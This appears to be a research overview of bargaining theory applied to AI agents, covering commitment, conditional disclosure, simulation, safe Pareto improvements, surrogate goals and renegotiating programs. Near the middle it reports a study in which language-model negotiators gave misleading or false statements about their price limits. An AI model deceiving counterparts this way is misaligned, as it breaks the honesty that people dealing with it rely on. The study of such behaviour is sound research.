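Fearon is cautious about how much this explains. If states often had private information about their strength, leaders should sometimes conclude from an opponent's firmness that they were less likely to win. He knows of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. Similarly, Alice offers Bob 20 every time, and whether the offer fails depends on which Bob she happens to meet.

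### The advantage of seeming stubborn

Bargainers can also waste time when both know exactly what a deal is worth. In Abreu and Gul's model, each bargainer has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning it always demands the same share and never accepts less. A flexible bargainer can imitate a stubborn one for as long as it likes before giving in.

Suppose Alice and Bob each demand 70 of 100 units, so whoever gives in gets 30. Delay reduces the value of any deal by 10% a month. If Alice is flexible, she loses about 3 units by waiting a month instead of taking 30 now. She gains 40 if Bob gives in, so she is willing to wait only if the chance of that is at least 3/40, or 7.5% a month. In the model's only equilibrium, each side gives in at exactly this rate.

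The longer Bob holds out, the more likely it is that he really is stubborn. If each bargainer began with a 10% chance of being stubborn, any flexible bargainer will have given in within about 31 months. A flexible bargainer who imitates a stubborn one expects 30 units, the same as from giving in immediately, because the chance of getting 70 only just makes up for the delay.

Now suppose Alice has a 10% chance of being stubborn and Bob only a 1% chance. Bob would have to hold out longer than Alice to convince the other that he is stubborn, so in equilibrium he gives in immediately with 90% probability. A flexible Alice then expects 66 units, a gain of 36 from the small chance that she is stubborn, and a flexible Bob expects 30.

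Alice can strengthen her position by asking for less. If both have a 10% chance of being stubborn and Alice demands 60 instead of 70, Bob loses more by waiting, because he is delaying a payoff of 40 rather than 30. He gives in immediately with 44% probability, which raises her expected payoff from 30 units to about 43.

Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, survey the research that followed. Patience helps a bargainer, as do modest demands. If the chance that each side is stubborn becomes very small, at similar rates for both, the delay disappears and the more patient bargainer gets more, provided stubborn types could make a wide enough range of demands. If both sides are very patient and only one might be stubborn, that one gets nearly everything its stubborn type would demand.

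These predictions depend on how stubborn bargainers behave. If they can choose their opening demand and then refuse to change it, almost any division is possible in equilibrium. In laboratory experiments, people imitated stubborn bargainers, but they made aggressive demands more often and took longer to agree than in the model.

If the same two sides bargain repeatedly, giving in once can lead to worse offers later. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) models a proposer who makes a new offer in every round and a vetoer whose type is private. Once the vetoer accepts a bad offer, the proposer knows she is weak and makes worse offers from then on. This makes her reluctant to accept, so a proposer who risks a breakdown to win a concession will probably fail. The vetoer may do better still by setting a threshold and having every offer below it rejected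 unseen, if the proposer is likely to meet it. Bob's floor of 40 could likewise hide how little he would have accepted.

### Disclosure with conditions

If each side bargains through a program the other can read, Bob can secure terms before he proves anything. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that reveal their private facts only to others who have made suitable commitments.

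In this game, each player first learns their type, meaning their private information, and then submits a commitment device, such as a computer program. The device takes the other players' devices as input and determines what the player does and which other players see their type. Players can hide their type but can't show a false one. They also share a random signal, which lets them coordinate on a lottery between outcomes.

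DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this game. A set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, meaning that some joint policy produces it. The policy may depend on everyone's types and on the shared signal.
- It is interim individually rational. Each player, knowing only their own type, expects at least as much as they could get if all the others were punishing them. The punishers know each other's types but hide them from the player they are punishing.

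The equilibria therefore include every efficient outcome that meets the second condition. As in Tennenholtz's proof, the devices carry out an agreed policy if they all match an agreed set, and otherwise punish the player whose device differs. Here the players also reveal their types to one another, but not to the player whose device differs.

Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for conditional commitments without disclosure. That theorem also required incentive compatibility, meaning that no player would gain by having the others treat them as a different type. Verified disclosure makes this condition unnecessary.

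Suppose t is 70% again. Alice's device offers Bob 55 if he proves that Carol will pay him 50, 25 if he proves that Carol will pay him 20, and 20 if he proves nothing. Bob's device shows Alice's device the evidence only if her device contains these terms. A strong Bob gets 55 instead of 50, a weak Bob gets 25 instead of 20, and Alice averages 66 instead of 56. If Alice had to take Bob's word, a weak Bob would claim to be strong and collect 55.

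Conditional disclosure doesn't always benefit everyone. If t were 50%, Alice would offer 50 without it, and no deal would fail. With the same devices, a weak Bob gets 25 instead of 50. The devices are still in equilibrium, but their only effect is to move 10 units from Bob to Alice on average.

### When ordinary disclosure fails

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, works through a case in which a country can't prove its strength without exposing a weakness. The numbers here are illustrative. Country 1 and Country 2 dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. Country 2 would win with probability 30% if its army is weak and 60% if it is strong. The expected value of war to Country 2 is therefore 20 or 50, the same as Bob's outside option.

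Country 1 makes one offer. If it offers 50, it keeps 50. If it offers 20, a weak Country 2 accepts and Country 1 keeps 80, but a strong Country 2 fights a war that is worth only 30 to Country 1. Country 1 therefore risks war by offering 20 if it thinks the chance that Country 2 is weak is above 40%.

Country 2 could let inspectors assess its army, but they would also find a weak point in its defences, which is in one of two places. If Country 1 attacked the right place, it would gain 5 units and Country 2 would lose 15. If it attacked the wrong place, it would lose 10. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, since it would lose 2.5 on average. After an inspection, it would offer a strong Country 2 its 50 units but also attack the weak point, leaving Country 2 with 35. A strong Country 2 does better by keeping the inspectors out and going to war.

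With conditional disclosure, Country 2 admits the inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to leave the weak point alone and to offer a share equal to Country 2's chance of winning. A strong Country 2 then gets 60 instead of the 50 it would expect from war, and Country 1 gets 40 instead of 30.

If the inspectors could assess the army without finding the weak point, Country 2 wouldn't need these conditions. A strong country would have nothing to lose by admitting the inspectors, so a refusal would be a sign of weakness. Each type of country that agrees to inspection makes refusal more revealing for the rest, a process economists call unraveling.

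DiGiovanni and Clifton also consider an auction in which two firms both pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins. Each firm's valuation is private and equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation, and a firm that values the prize at $80 bids $32 and expects to gain $32. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the lower valuation can bid nothing and the other can win with a tiny bid. A firm with an $80 valuation then expects to gain almost $64. The disclosures must be verifiable, because otherwise either firm would claim the higher valuation.

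### A program for conditional disclosure

Devices that recognise only an agreed set of devices are as fragile as Tennenholtz's exact-copy program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's simulation program, which usually copies what its opponent would do but, with a small probability e, cooperates unconditionally.

Their version simulates the other programs to find out whether they would disclose their types and carry out the agreed policy. If they would do both, it does the same. Otherwise it usually punishes them. With probability e, it discloses its own type without checking. Shared random numbers make all the programs stop simulating at the same time. The programs can't detect how deep in the chain of simulations they are, because a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate only in the simulation.

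Copies of this program always carry out the agreed policy. A player who submits a different program can gain a little from the unconditional cooperation, but no more than

u × (1/(1 − e)² − 1),

where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 100 and e is 1%, the limit is about 2 units. The simulations end only when the random number falls below e at two levels in a row, which takes about 10,000 levels on average when e is 1%. The number of program calls also grows exponentially with depth, so the program is better evidence that conditional disclosure is possible than a practical way to do it.

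Bob also has to prove that the code he shares is the code that will act for him. If Alice can read all of it, she may learn his outside option before she commits to anything. To prevent this, he could keep his private facts in a separate module. Alternatively, both agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the agents have agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Revealing a strategy also has other risks, even when it contains no private facts.

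*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that the two sides' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

### What disclosure can't settle

The theorem assumes that players can prove their types. Bob can show Alice a written offer from Carol, although Carol might have signed it just to help him. He would find it harder to prove how patient he is or how much he would mind losing the deal. If he can't prove these things, any agreement has to give him a reason to be honest about them, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem applies again wherever its conditions hold.

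The theorem also assumes that the players start with the same probabilities for each other's types. If Alice thinks Bob is probably weak and Bob thinks she should consider that less likely, they may disagree about which agreements are worth joining even before anyone discloses anything.

Even if Alice and Bob could prove every relevant fact, they would still have to agree on how to divide the gain. The folk theorem allows any division that gives a weak Bob at least 20 and a strong one at least 50. Alice might propose the terms above, which give him 25 or 55. Bob might propose an equal split of the gain over his outside option, which would give him 60 if he is weak and 75 if he is strong. When t is 70%, Alice would average 66 under her terms but only 35.5 under his, less than the 56 she could expect without any disclosure.

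DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents must coordinate on an outcome or be flexible about which one they accept. If Alice and Bob each submit a device that accepts only its owner's terms, the deal fails, as it did when their programs favoured different splits. Bob still has Carol's offer, but Alice gets nothing.

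## What are the risks of announcing such leverage, or of relying on it?

The devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's game read one another before anyone acts, so every commitment is noticed. Outside such a game, the other side may hear an announcement too late or not believe it.

Suppose Alice binds herself to demand 70 of 100 units and tells Bob. If he verifies this before choosing his own demand, he takes the remaining 30. Otherwise he demands 50, and neither gets anything. If she had stayed flexible, she could have asked for 50 and got it. If p is the probability that he verifies in time, she expects 70p units from binding herself, which is more than 50 only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

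Alice's commitment works only if the message reaches Bob, he can confirm that the commitment is real, and he then gives way. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed about 73% of the time, and Alice expects 51 units, barely more than the safe 50. If each succeeds 85% of the time, she expects only 43. A smaller demand needs an even higher chance of success. For a demand of 60, p must exceed 5/6, because she gains less from success and still gets nothing in a clash.

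### The delay before verification

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* treats making a commitment and communicating it as separate steps, possibly with a delay between them. In that model, bargaining itself starts only when each side knows which program the other has committed to. Until then, Alice may already be committed while Bob is still deciding.

Suppose Bob has a 5% chance each day of locking in a demand of 50 without verifying anything. If verification takes six days, there is a 74% chance that he is still undecided at the end, and binding herself leaves Alice slightly better off. If it takes seven days, the chance falls to 70%, and binding herself leaves her worse off.

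Alice could protect herself from a late message by demanding 70 only if Bob had verified her program before choosing, and 50 otherwise. But this would penalize Bob for checking first, and it would also remove his reason to check. He checks an unconditional commitment because he gets nothing if he clashes with it, and Alice's conditional demand removes that clash.

### How well does Bob have to see?

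Economists have studied what happens to a commitment when the other side sees it imperfectly. In this game, Alice's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Alice chooses down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Alice gets 1 more from choosing up than from choosing down, whatever Bob does. Without a commitment, Bob expects her to choose up, so he chooses left and she gets 2. If she visibly commits to down, he chooses right and she gets 3. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a leader with these payoffs can get 3.5 by committing to choose up or down with equal probability, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Neither commitment helps the leader if the follower can't observe it.

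Now suppose Bob misreads Alice's choice 1% of the time. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first. If Bob is sure that Alice has committed to down, he will dismiss any sign of up as a mistake and choose right. Alice can then choose up and get 4. So Bob can't be sure, and in the only equilibrium without randomisation, Alice gets 2.

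*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* argues that this depends on ruling out randomisation. In the example here, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice chooses down 99% of the time. Bob chooses right when he sees down, and chooses left about half the time when he sees up. Alice then averages 2.99, almost as much as with a perfectly visible commitment to down. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality, and found no support for his result among experienced players.

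A small cost of looking can cause similar trouble. If Bob already knows what Alice will do, he won't pay to check, and if he doesn't check, she has no reason to do it. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games the payoffs are then the same as if the second player couldn't observe the first at all. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) gives a more hopeful result. It shows that a contest in which the second player chooses how precise a signal to buy has an equilibrium with randomisation that fully preserves the value of commitment.

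These results matter most when Alice would like to break her commitment if nobody were watching. A demand of 70 doesn't fit that description, since she wants 70 anyway if Bob is going to take 30. With that demand, poor visibility hurts her because it leads to clashes.

### What Bob can do with the news

Announcing a commitment too early gives Bob time to make one of his own. Suppose Alice says on Monday that she will be bound to 70 by Friday. If Bob binds himself to 70 first and she finds out in time, her best reply is to take 30. If he does this with probability h and otherwise gives way, she expects 70 − 40h, which is more than 50 only if h is below 1/2. If she can't stop her own commitment from taking effect, she gets nothing when he commits first, and h has to be below 2/7 for her to expect more than 50.

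An agent that can't yet make the commitment it wants might avoid learning about the other side's commitments until it can. As *A high-level model of AI bargaining* explains, the other side then gains less by committing in the meantime, because a commitment can't influence an agent that doesn't know about it. But if both sides do this, they risk a clash.

A concession rule is also risky to reveal. Suppose Bob's program starts by asking for 60, comes down by 5 units each round and stops at 30. If Alice has read the program and loses little by waiting, she will wait six rounds and keep 70. Programs that back down when demands clash have the same weakness, as DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”*. Bob does better to reveal a floor, and to do so only if it is higher than what Alice would have offered anyway.

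Experiments with language models show that revealing information can help or hurt. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, each trading with copies of itself. In one game, three buyers and three sellers simultaneously named prices. When the models knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade. When they knew the exact figures, they asked for more, many trades failed, and the share fell to 64.1%.

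Erdogan and colleagues also had one buyer and one seller bargain over a single good, scoring an equal split as 1 and no deal as 0. When the models learned exactly what the good was worth to each side, rather than just whether a profitable deal existed, Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, while GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83. The models did not learn how the other side would decide, but the results still show that knowing how far one can push may lead to harder demands, depending on who is bargaining.

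### Bluffs and doubtful commitments

Alice could claim to be bound to 70 when she isn't. If Bob ignores the claim, she can still ask for 50. If he believes it, she gets 70. If he checks and finds that she is free to back down, he may bind himself to 70 and leave her 30. She gains 20 units if he believes her and loses 20 if he catches her, so bluffing is worthwhile only if he is more likely to believe her than to catch her. Getting caught can also make her later commitments less credible. If the chance that others respond to a genuine commitment falls from 80% to 60%, its value to her falls from 56 units to 42, and she should ask for 50 instead.

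Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied claims that language models made to each other without proof. Buyers and sellers exchanged messages and price offers, and in some trials only one side knew the other's limit. Another model rated the informed side's honesty about its own limit on a scale from 0 (an outright lie) through 1 (misleading but technically true) to 4 (fully helpful). The average ratings were between 1.0 and 1.3. The uninformed side was fairly trusting.

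The informed side still did worse in all five models. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained and only the seller knew both limits, the buyer got 70% of the gains. The uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's limit in about two thirds of trials, while the informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. Knowing the other side's limit seems to have made them too accommodating, and misleading messages didn't make up for it.

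Bob may know that Alice has made a commitment but not how strong it is. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) models this with a borrower who promises interest but can default, in which case a court hands her assets to the lender. If the lender knows she has assets worth 0.75, she can credibly offer 50% interest and gain 0.25. If her assets are worth 0.39, she can credibly offer only 30% and gains 0.21. If the lender can't see her assets, the borrower gains 0.21 in both cases.

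A borrower with few assets would copy the 50% offer and then default, so the lender would invest less. A borrower who meant to repay could then do better by offering a slightly lower rate, provided the lender believed her. A borrower planning to default would gain nothing from the lower rate, since she wouldn't pay the interest, and she would lose some of the investment. Borrowers would therefore stop making the same offer, and Li shows that everyone ends up with the terms of the weakest borrower.

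Proof of some strength helps only if it rules out the weakest case. If the lender learned that the borrower's assets were worth either 0.56 or 0.75, she would gain 0.24 in both cases. This result applies to a single deal and assumes a standard restriction on what people infer from unexpected offers. Earlier research on repeated relationships found that hidden commitment power can make a difference.

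### Cases nobody foresaw

An irrevocable commitment can fail even if Bob sees it and believes it. Suppose Alice has bound herself to demand 70 of 100, and Bob is about to accept 30 when Carol unexpectedly offers him 40. If Alice could change her demand, she could offer him 45 and keep 55. Because she can't, Bob takes Carol's offer and Alice gets nothing. She could have included an exception for outside offers, but then Bob would have a reason to seek such an offer, or to invent one if she couldn't check.

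Waiting until more is known avoids such surprises, but it can also rule out deals that benefit everyone only while they share the same uncertainty. Suppose Alice and Bob each own a plot of land and know that one plot has oil, but not which. Both may prefer to agree now to share the oil rather than gamble on getting all or none of it. Once they find out who has the oil, that person has no reason to share. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses similar reasoning to question the common view that people should put off long-lasting agreements until after an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid progress in AI.

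### Who gains when one side is easy to predict?

Bob might let Alice simulate him, which would reveal how he decides. Kovařík and colleagues show that this can help both of them, only Alice, only Bob, or neither.

In one trust game, Alice can give $100,000 to an AI system run by a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. If Alice can't predict what the system will do, she keeps her money and neither side gains.

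Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and learn what it will do. If she always did, Bobble would always cooperate, but then she would be tempted to save the fee, and Bobble would be tempted to defect. In equilibrium, both mix their choices:

- Bobble gains $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting, it gains $150,000 if Alice trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two options are equally good if she trusts it blindly 1/6 of the time.
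- Compared with trusting blindly, simulation saves Alice $100,000 whenever the system would have defected. This is just worth the $7,000 fee if the system defects 7% of the time.

Bobble then gains $25,000 on average and Alice gains 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250. She would still gain at any fee below $20,000. A lower fee leads Bobble to defect less often, but doesn't lead Alice to simulate more often. Alice keeping her money is still an equilibrium, so Bobble's predictability makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

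In their commitment game, Alice's ability to simulate Bob can hurt her, even when it is free.

| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so without simulation he chooses left and she chooses down, which gives Alice 2 and Bob 1. If Bob expects Alice to simulate him and make her best reply, he does better by choosing right, and she then chooses up, which gives Alice 1 and Bob 2. Free simulation adds this second equilibrium to the first. If someone paid Alice even a little to simulate, she would always do it, and only the second equilibrium, which is worse for her, would remain.

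Only the predictor gains from prediction in games of pure conflict. Suppose Bob picks a number from 1 to 10, and Alice wins 1 unit from him if she guesses it but otherwise pays him 1. She loses 0.8 units on average if she guesses at random, but wins every time if she can simulate him for free.

Both parties lose if one can easily simulate the other and their cooperation depends on privacy. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people could start a business that earns each of them 100 units, with one of them choosing a password to protect the profits. If the other could easily simulate that choice, they could steal the money, so the person choosing the password would refuse to join and both would miss out on the profits.

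These results assume that simulation reveals exactly what the other side will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* covers the case where Alice learns only the probabilities. In its trust game, she and Bob each gain $20,000 if his robot cooperates. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and he gains $100,000. Once she has paid to simulate the robot, she will trust it as long as it cooperates more than 83.3% of the time. Bob therefore has no reason to make it much more reliable than that, which leaves her too little profit to cover even a $2,000 simulation fee, so she walks away, as she would have without simulation.

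Simulation can help again if Alice can also choose to trust Bob partially, which gives her less to gain and less to lose. She then prefers partial trust to full trust if the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to keep the robot's cooperation rate above that level, and Alice's profit can then cover the simulation fee.

### When a helper does harm

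*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI adviser can leave Alice worse off even if it is well informed and shares her goals.

One of their examples has the same payoffs as the game with noisy observation, except that Alice must guess which of two equally likely states is true if she chooses up, and she loses 10 units if she guesses wrong. Without advice, she chooses down, Bob chooses right, and she gets 3. If Bob knows that an adviser will privately tell her the true state, he expects her to choose up, so he chooses left and she gets 2. Not knowing the state had kept her from choosing up, much as committing to down would have done.

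Public advice can do more damage. In another example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. The attacker expects 1.5 units from a minor attack, 0.5 from a major one and 1 from not attacking, so it makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2 units.

If the defender also has an adviser that can prove its strength, the adviser does so whenever the defender is strong, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. If the adviser offers no proof, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and makes a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender averages −3.5 with the adviser and 2 without it, even though the adviser always does what is best for the defender at the time. Mattsson and colleagues point out that the adviser could avoid this by committing in advance to stay silent.

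### Ways to disclose

Alice can say nothing, make a bare claim, or make a commitment that Bob can verify. She can also commit to only part of her policy.

| | What Bob learns | What Alice risks |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing directly, but he may draw conclusions if he knows she could have offered proof | He ignores a commitment he doesn't know about, or assumes that she is weak |
| Bare claim | What she wants him to believe | He ignores it, or catches her bluffing |
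| Verifiable commitment | What she will do, and possibly how far she will give way | He verifies it too late, or she can't adapt when circumstances change |
| Partial commitment | Some limits on what she will do | He pushes her to those limits, or doubts that the part she left open will be tough |

A floor is one kind of partial commitment. If Alice commits only to never accepting less than 40, she clashes with Bob only if he insists on more than 60, whereas if she is bound to 70, she clashes with any demand above 30. The floor is safer, but it may get her only 40. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests other partial commitments, such as adopting a decision theory or leaving later decisions to a successor. An agent can make these commitments early and choose its exact program once it knows more.

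Agents reveal less in the system described in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*. Each agent proposes only what it will do in the present situation, without disclosing what it would do in others. The proposals become binding only if everyone accepts them, so no agent is bound by a commitment the others didn't see. But an agent that does well without a deal can decline, so this kind of commitment gives the others little leverage over it.

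Cooperation based on correlation needs no announcement, because Alice doesn't have to make her commitment credible to anyone else. She doesn't risk sending a message too late or having a bluff exposed, but she can still be wrong about how similar the others are to her.

### Relying on leverage that isn't there

Bob may also overestimate how well Alice can predict him. In the earlier example with refusers and pushovers, he would refuse low offers if he thought she predicted him correctly 90% of the time. If she is only guessing, he gets 5 units less on average than a pushover.

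Bob's leverage also depends on Alice acting on her prediction. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave language models information about what the other side wanted in a negotiation over several issues. The models took account of it accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better terms. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Bob can't count on his policy to change such a negotiator's offer, even if the negotiator understands him well.

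An agent that acts on an overestimate of its similarity to another agent ends up worse off. In the distant galaxies example, if Alice helps Bob because she thinks her evidential influence on him is 0.6 when it is really 0.2, she loses 0.8 units.

Alice may also be too optimistic about how readily Bob will give way, even if her estimates are right on average. Suppose he would give way to a demand of 70 with probability 65%, so binding herself is worth 45.5 units, less than the safe 50. Half the time she estimates the probability at 55% and asks for 50. The other half she estimates it at 75%, expects 52.5 units from binding herself, and does so. Overall, she averages 47.75 units. Her mistakes don't cancel out, because she binds herself only when her estimate is too high. A safety net would reduce what she loses in each clash, but it might also lead Bob to demand more.

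## Can the damage of failed bargaining be reduced without changing the terms?

A safety net would make a failed deal less damaging, but neither Alice nor Bob will accept one that obliges them to ask for less. They may still be able to keep both demands and change only what happens when the demands clash.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each lets a commission it trusts decide whether to send the army to demand the desert or use it only to defend the country's borders. In each pair of payoffs, Aliceland's comes first.

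| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also do without armies and send only their leaders. If both leaders demanded the desert, they couldn't fight a war, so each country would get 1 instead of −3. The other payoffs would stay the same. Neither country will disarm alone, because an armed neighbour would then gain 5 and leave it with −5.

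Suppose both parliaments tell their commissions to send only leaders, but to treat a clash between leaders as worth −3 to each side. The commissions now face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that nobody dies if both demand the desert. Each parliament gives this instruction only if the other does too, since otherwise the other could send its army.

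A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer's version assumes that the agents never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does. It also assumes that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the scale of the payoffs.

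If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the countries go to war one time in sixteen and average 0.75 each. Under the new instructions, they average 1 each. The parliaments can't lose by the change whatever these probabilities are, so they don't need to know them.

That is the main difference from agreeing on a fair split. If Aliceland is confident that Bobbesia will hold back, it expects 2 and has no reason to accept an equal split worth 1. But it can accept the new instructions, because it still gets 2 if Bobbesia holds back. As DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the parties don't have to share a standard of fairness, and even advanced AI systems might fail to share one.

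However, an option better than the default may not be the best available. Aliceland might do better still by ordering its commission to demand the desert every time. Oesterheld has described this as a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. When each side would choose a safe Pareto improvement for itself is a separate question that still needs an answer.

### Redirecting a threat

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. Suppose an AI agent runs Bob's business, and Alice threatens to pay for advertisements attacking the business unless the agent gives her something worth 60. The advertisements would cost Bob 100. If the agent concedes 40% of the time, a threat costs him 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 100 = 84 on average.

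Now Bob makes his agent care about Alice burning her own money as much as it cares about her spending it on advertisements. She can threaten to burn the money, and the agent still concedes 40% of the time. When it refuses, she burns the money and Bob loses nothing, so his average loss falls to 0.4 × 60 = 24.

Alice doesn't lose by the change. If carrying out either threat costs her 10, and she gains 60 when the agent concedes, she expects 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 10 = 18 either way. The agent could give her a reason to switch by responding to a threat to burn 9 as it would to a threat to spend 10 on advertisements. She would then expect 18.6. DiGiovanni suggests that a larger discount could compensate threateners who aren't certain the agent will respond as promised.

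In general, if the agent concedes with probability c, redirecting the threat saves Bob 100(1 − c), so he doesn't need to know whether conceding 40% of the time was wise. He also doesn't need to work out which threats Alice is entitled to make, as he would if he refused threats outright. The saving assumes that Alice makes threats no more often than before. With these numbers, Bob would be worse off only if she made them more than 3.5 times as often.

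Bob doesn't mind if Alice burns her money, so once she has made the harmless threat, he would like his agent to refuse every time, which would reduce his loss to zero. If Alice expects that, she goes back to threatening him with advertisements. The surrogate goal therefore works only if she believes that the agent really has it and that Bob can't overrule the agent.

### Surrogate goals in language models

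Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to harmless threats as they would to harmful ones (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, 2026). They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the amount of money it would have spent spreading them.

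The researchers compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on example responses, so that it would treat the two kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step method asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the translation. Each step used a separate conversation.
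- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The separate conversations deal with Bob's temptation. The last step presents the model with only an ordinary threat, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that the real threat is harmless.

The researchers tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. They sampled 20 responses to each scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt was much less accurate. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation, so the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

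A model with a surrogate goal might also protect money from fire when nobody is making a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for this in 1,216 other scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they didn't, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions, while the three-step method had little or no effect on such scores. The researchers favour the three-step method overall.

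These are old models, and the task was simple, since the target could only give in or refuse. A real business might respond to hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiment also had no live threatener, so it tests whether a model can carry out Bob's half of the arrangement, not whether Alice would trust it enough to change her threat.

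### Simulating the conflict

Two sides can also agree to bargain as they would have anyway but, if they fail to reach a deal, to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A simple version is a lottery that gives each side the disputed territory with the same probability that it would have won the war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

In the earlier example of two states dividing $100, war was worth $30 to each. If a lottery with the same even odds replaced war, failure would be worth $50 to each, because neither would pay to fight. The states would have to commit to bargain as though failure were still worth $30. Otherwise neither would accept less than $50, and a state that had expected to get $60 from a timid opponent would lose by agreeing to the lottery.

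The loser also has to hand over the territory even though it could still fight for it. And the two sides have to agree on the odds, but disagreement about them may be why they were going to fight.

### Programs that renegotiate

If each side's program can read the other's, as in a program equilibrium, the programs can include a step for when bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two AI assistants have to choose one of three meeting slots for their owners, Alice and Bob. The first slot is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the second 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and the third 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot because it thinks the other will probably give way.

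Alice could wrap her original program in a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether Bob's program also renegotiates. If not, it runs her original program.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it compares the replacements that the two programs propose. Each replacement must leave both sides at least as well off.
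4. If the proposals match, it carries out its part. If they don't, it does what her original program would have done.

If neither original program would accept the other's slot, both renegotiation programs can propose the third slot, and Alice and Bob get 1 each instead of nothing. If one of the original programs would have accepted the other's slot, the outcome is the same as it would be without renegotiation.

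DiGiovanni and colleagues show that Alice never does worse by using a program that can renegotiate, as long as Bob's program won't treat hers worse for having that ability. If their renegotiation proposals don't match, she gets what she would have got without renegotiating. This holds even if she and Bob have mistaken beliefs about each other, so the result doesn't assume that they reach a Nash equilibrium.

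Renegotiation can still fail if the proposals don't match. The researchers therefore let each program name a set of acceptable replacements, and this set can depend on what the other program would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

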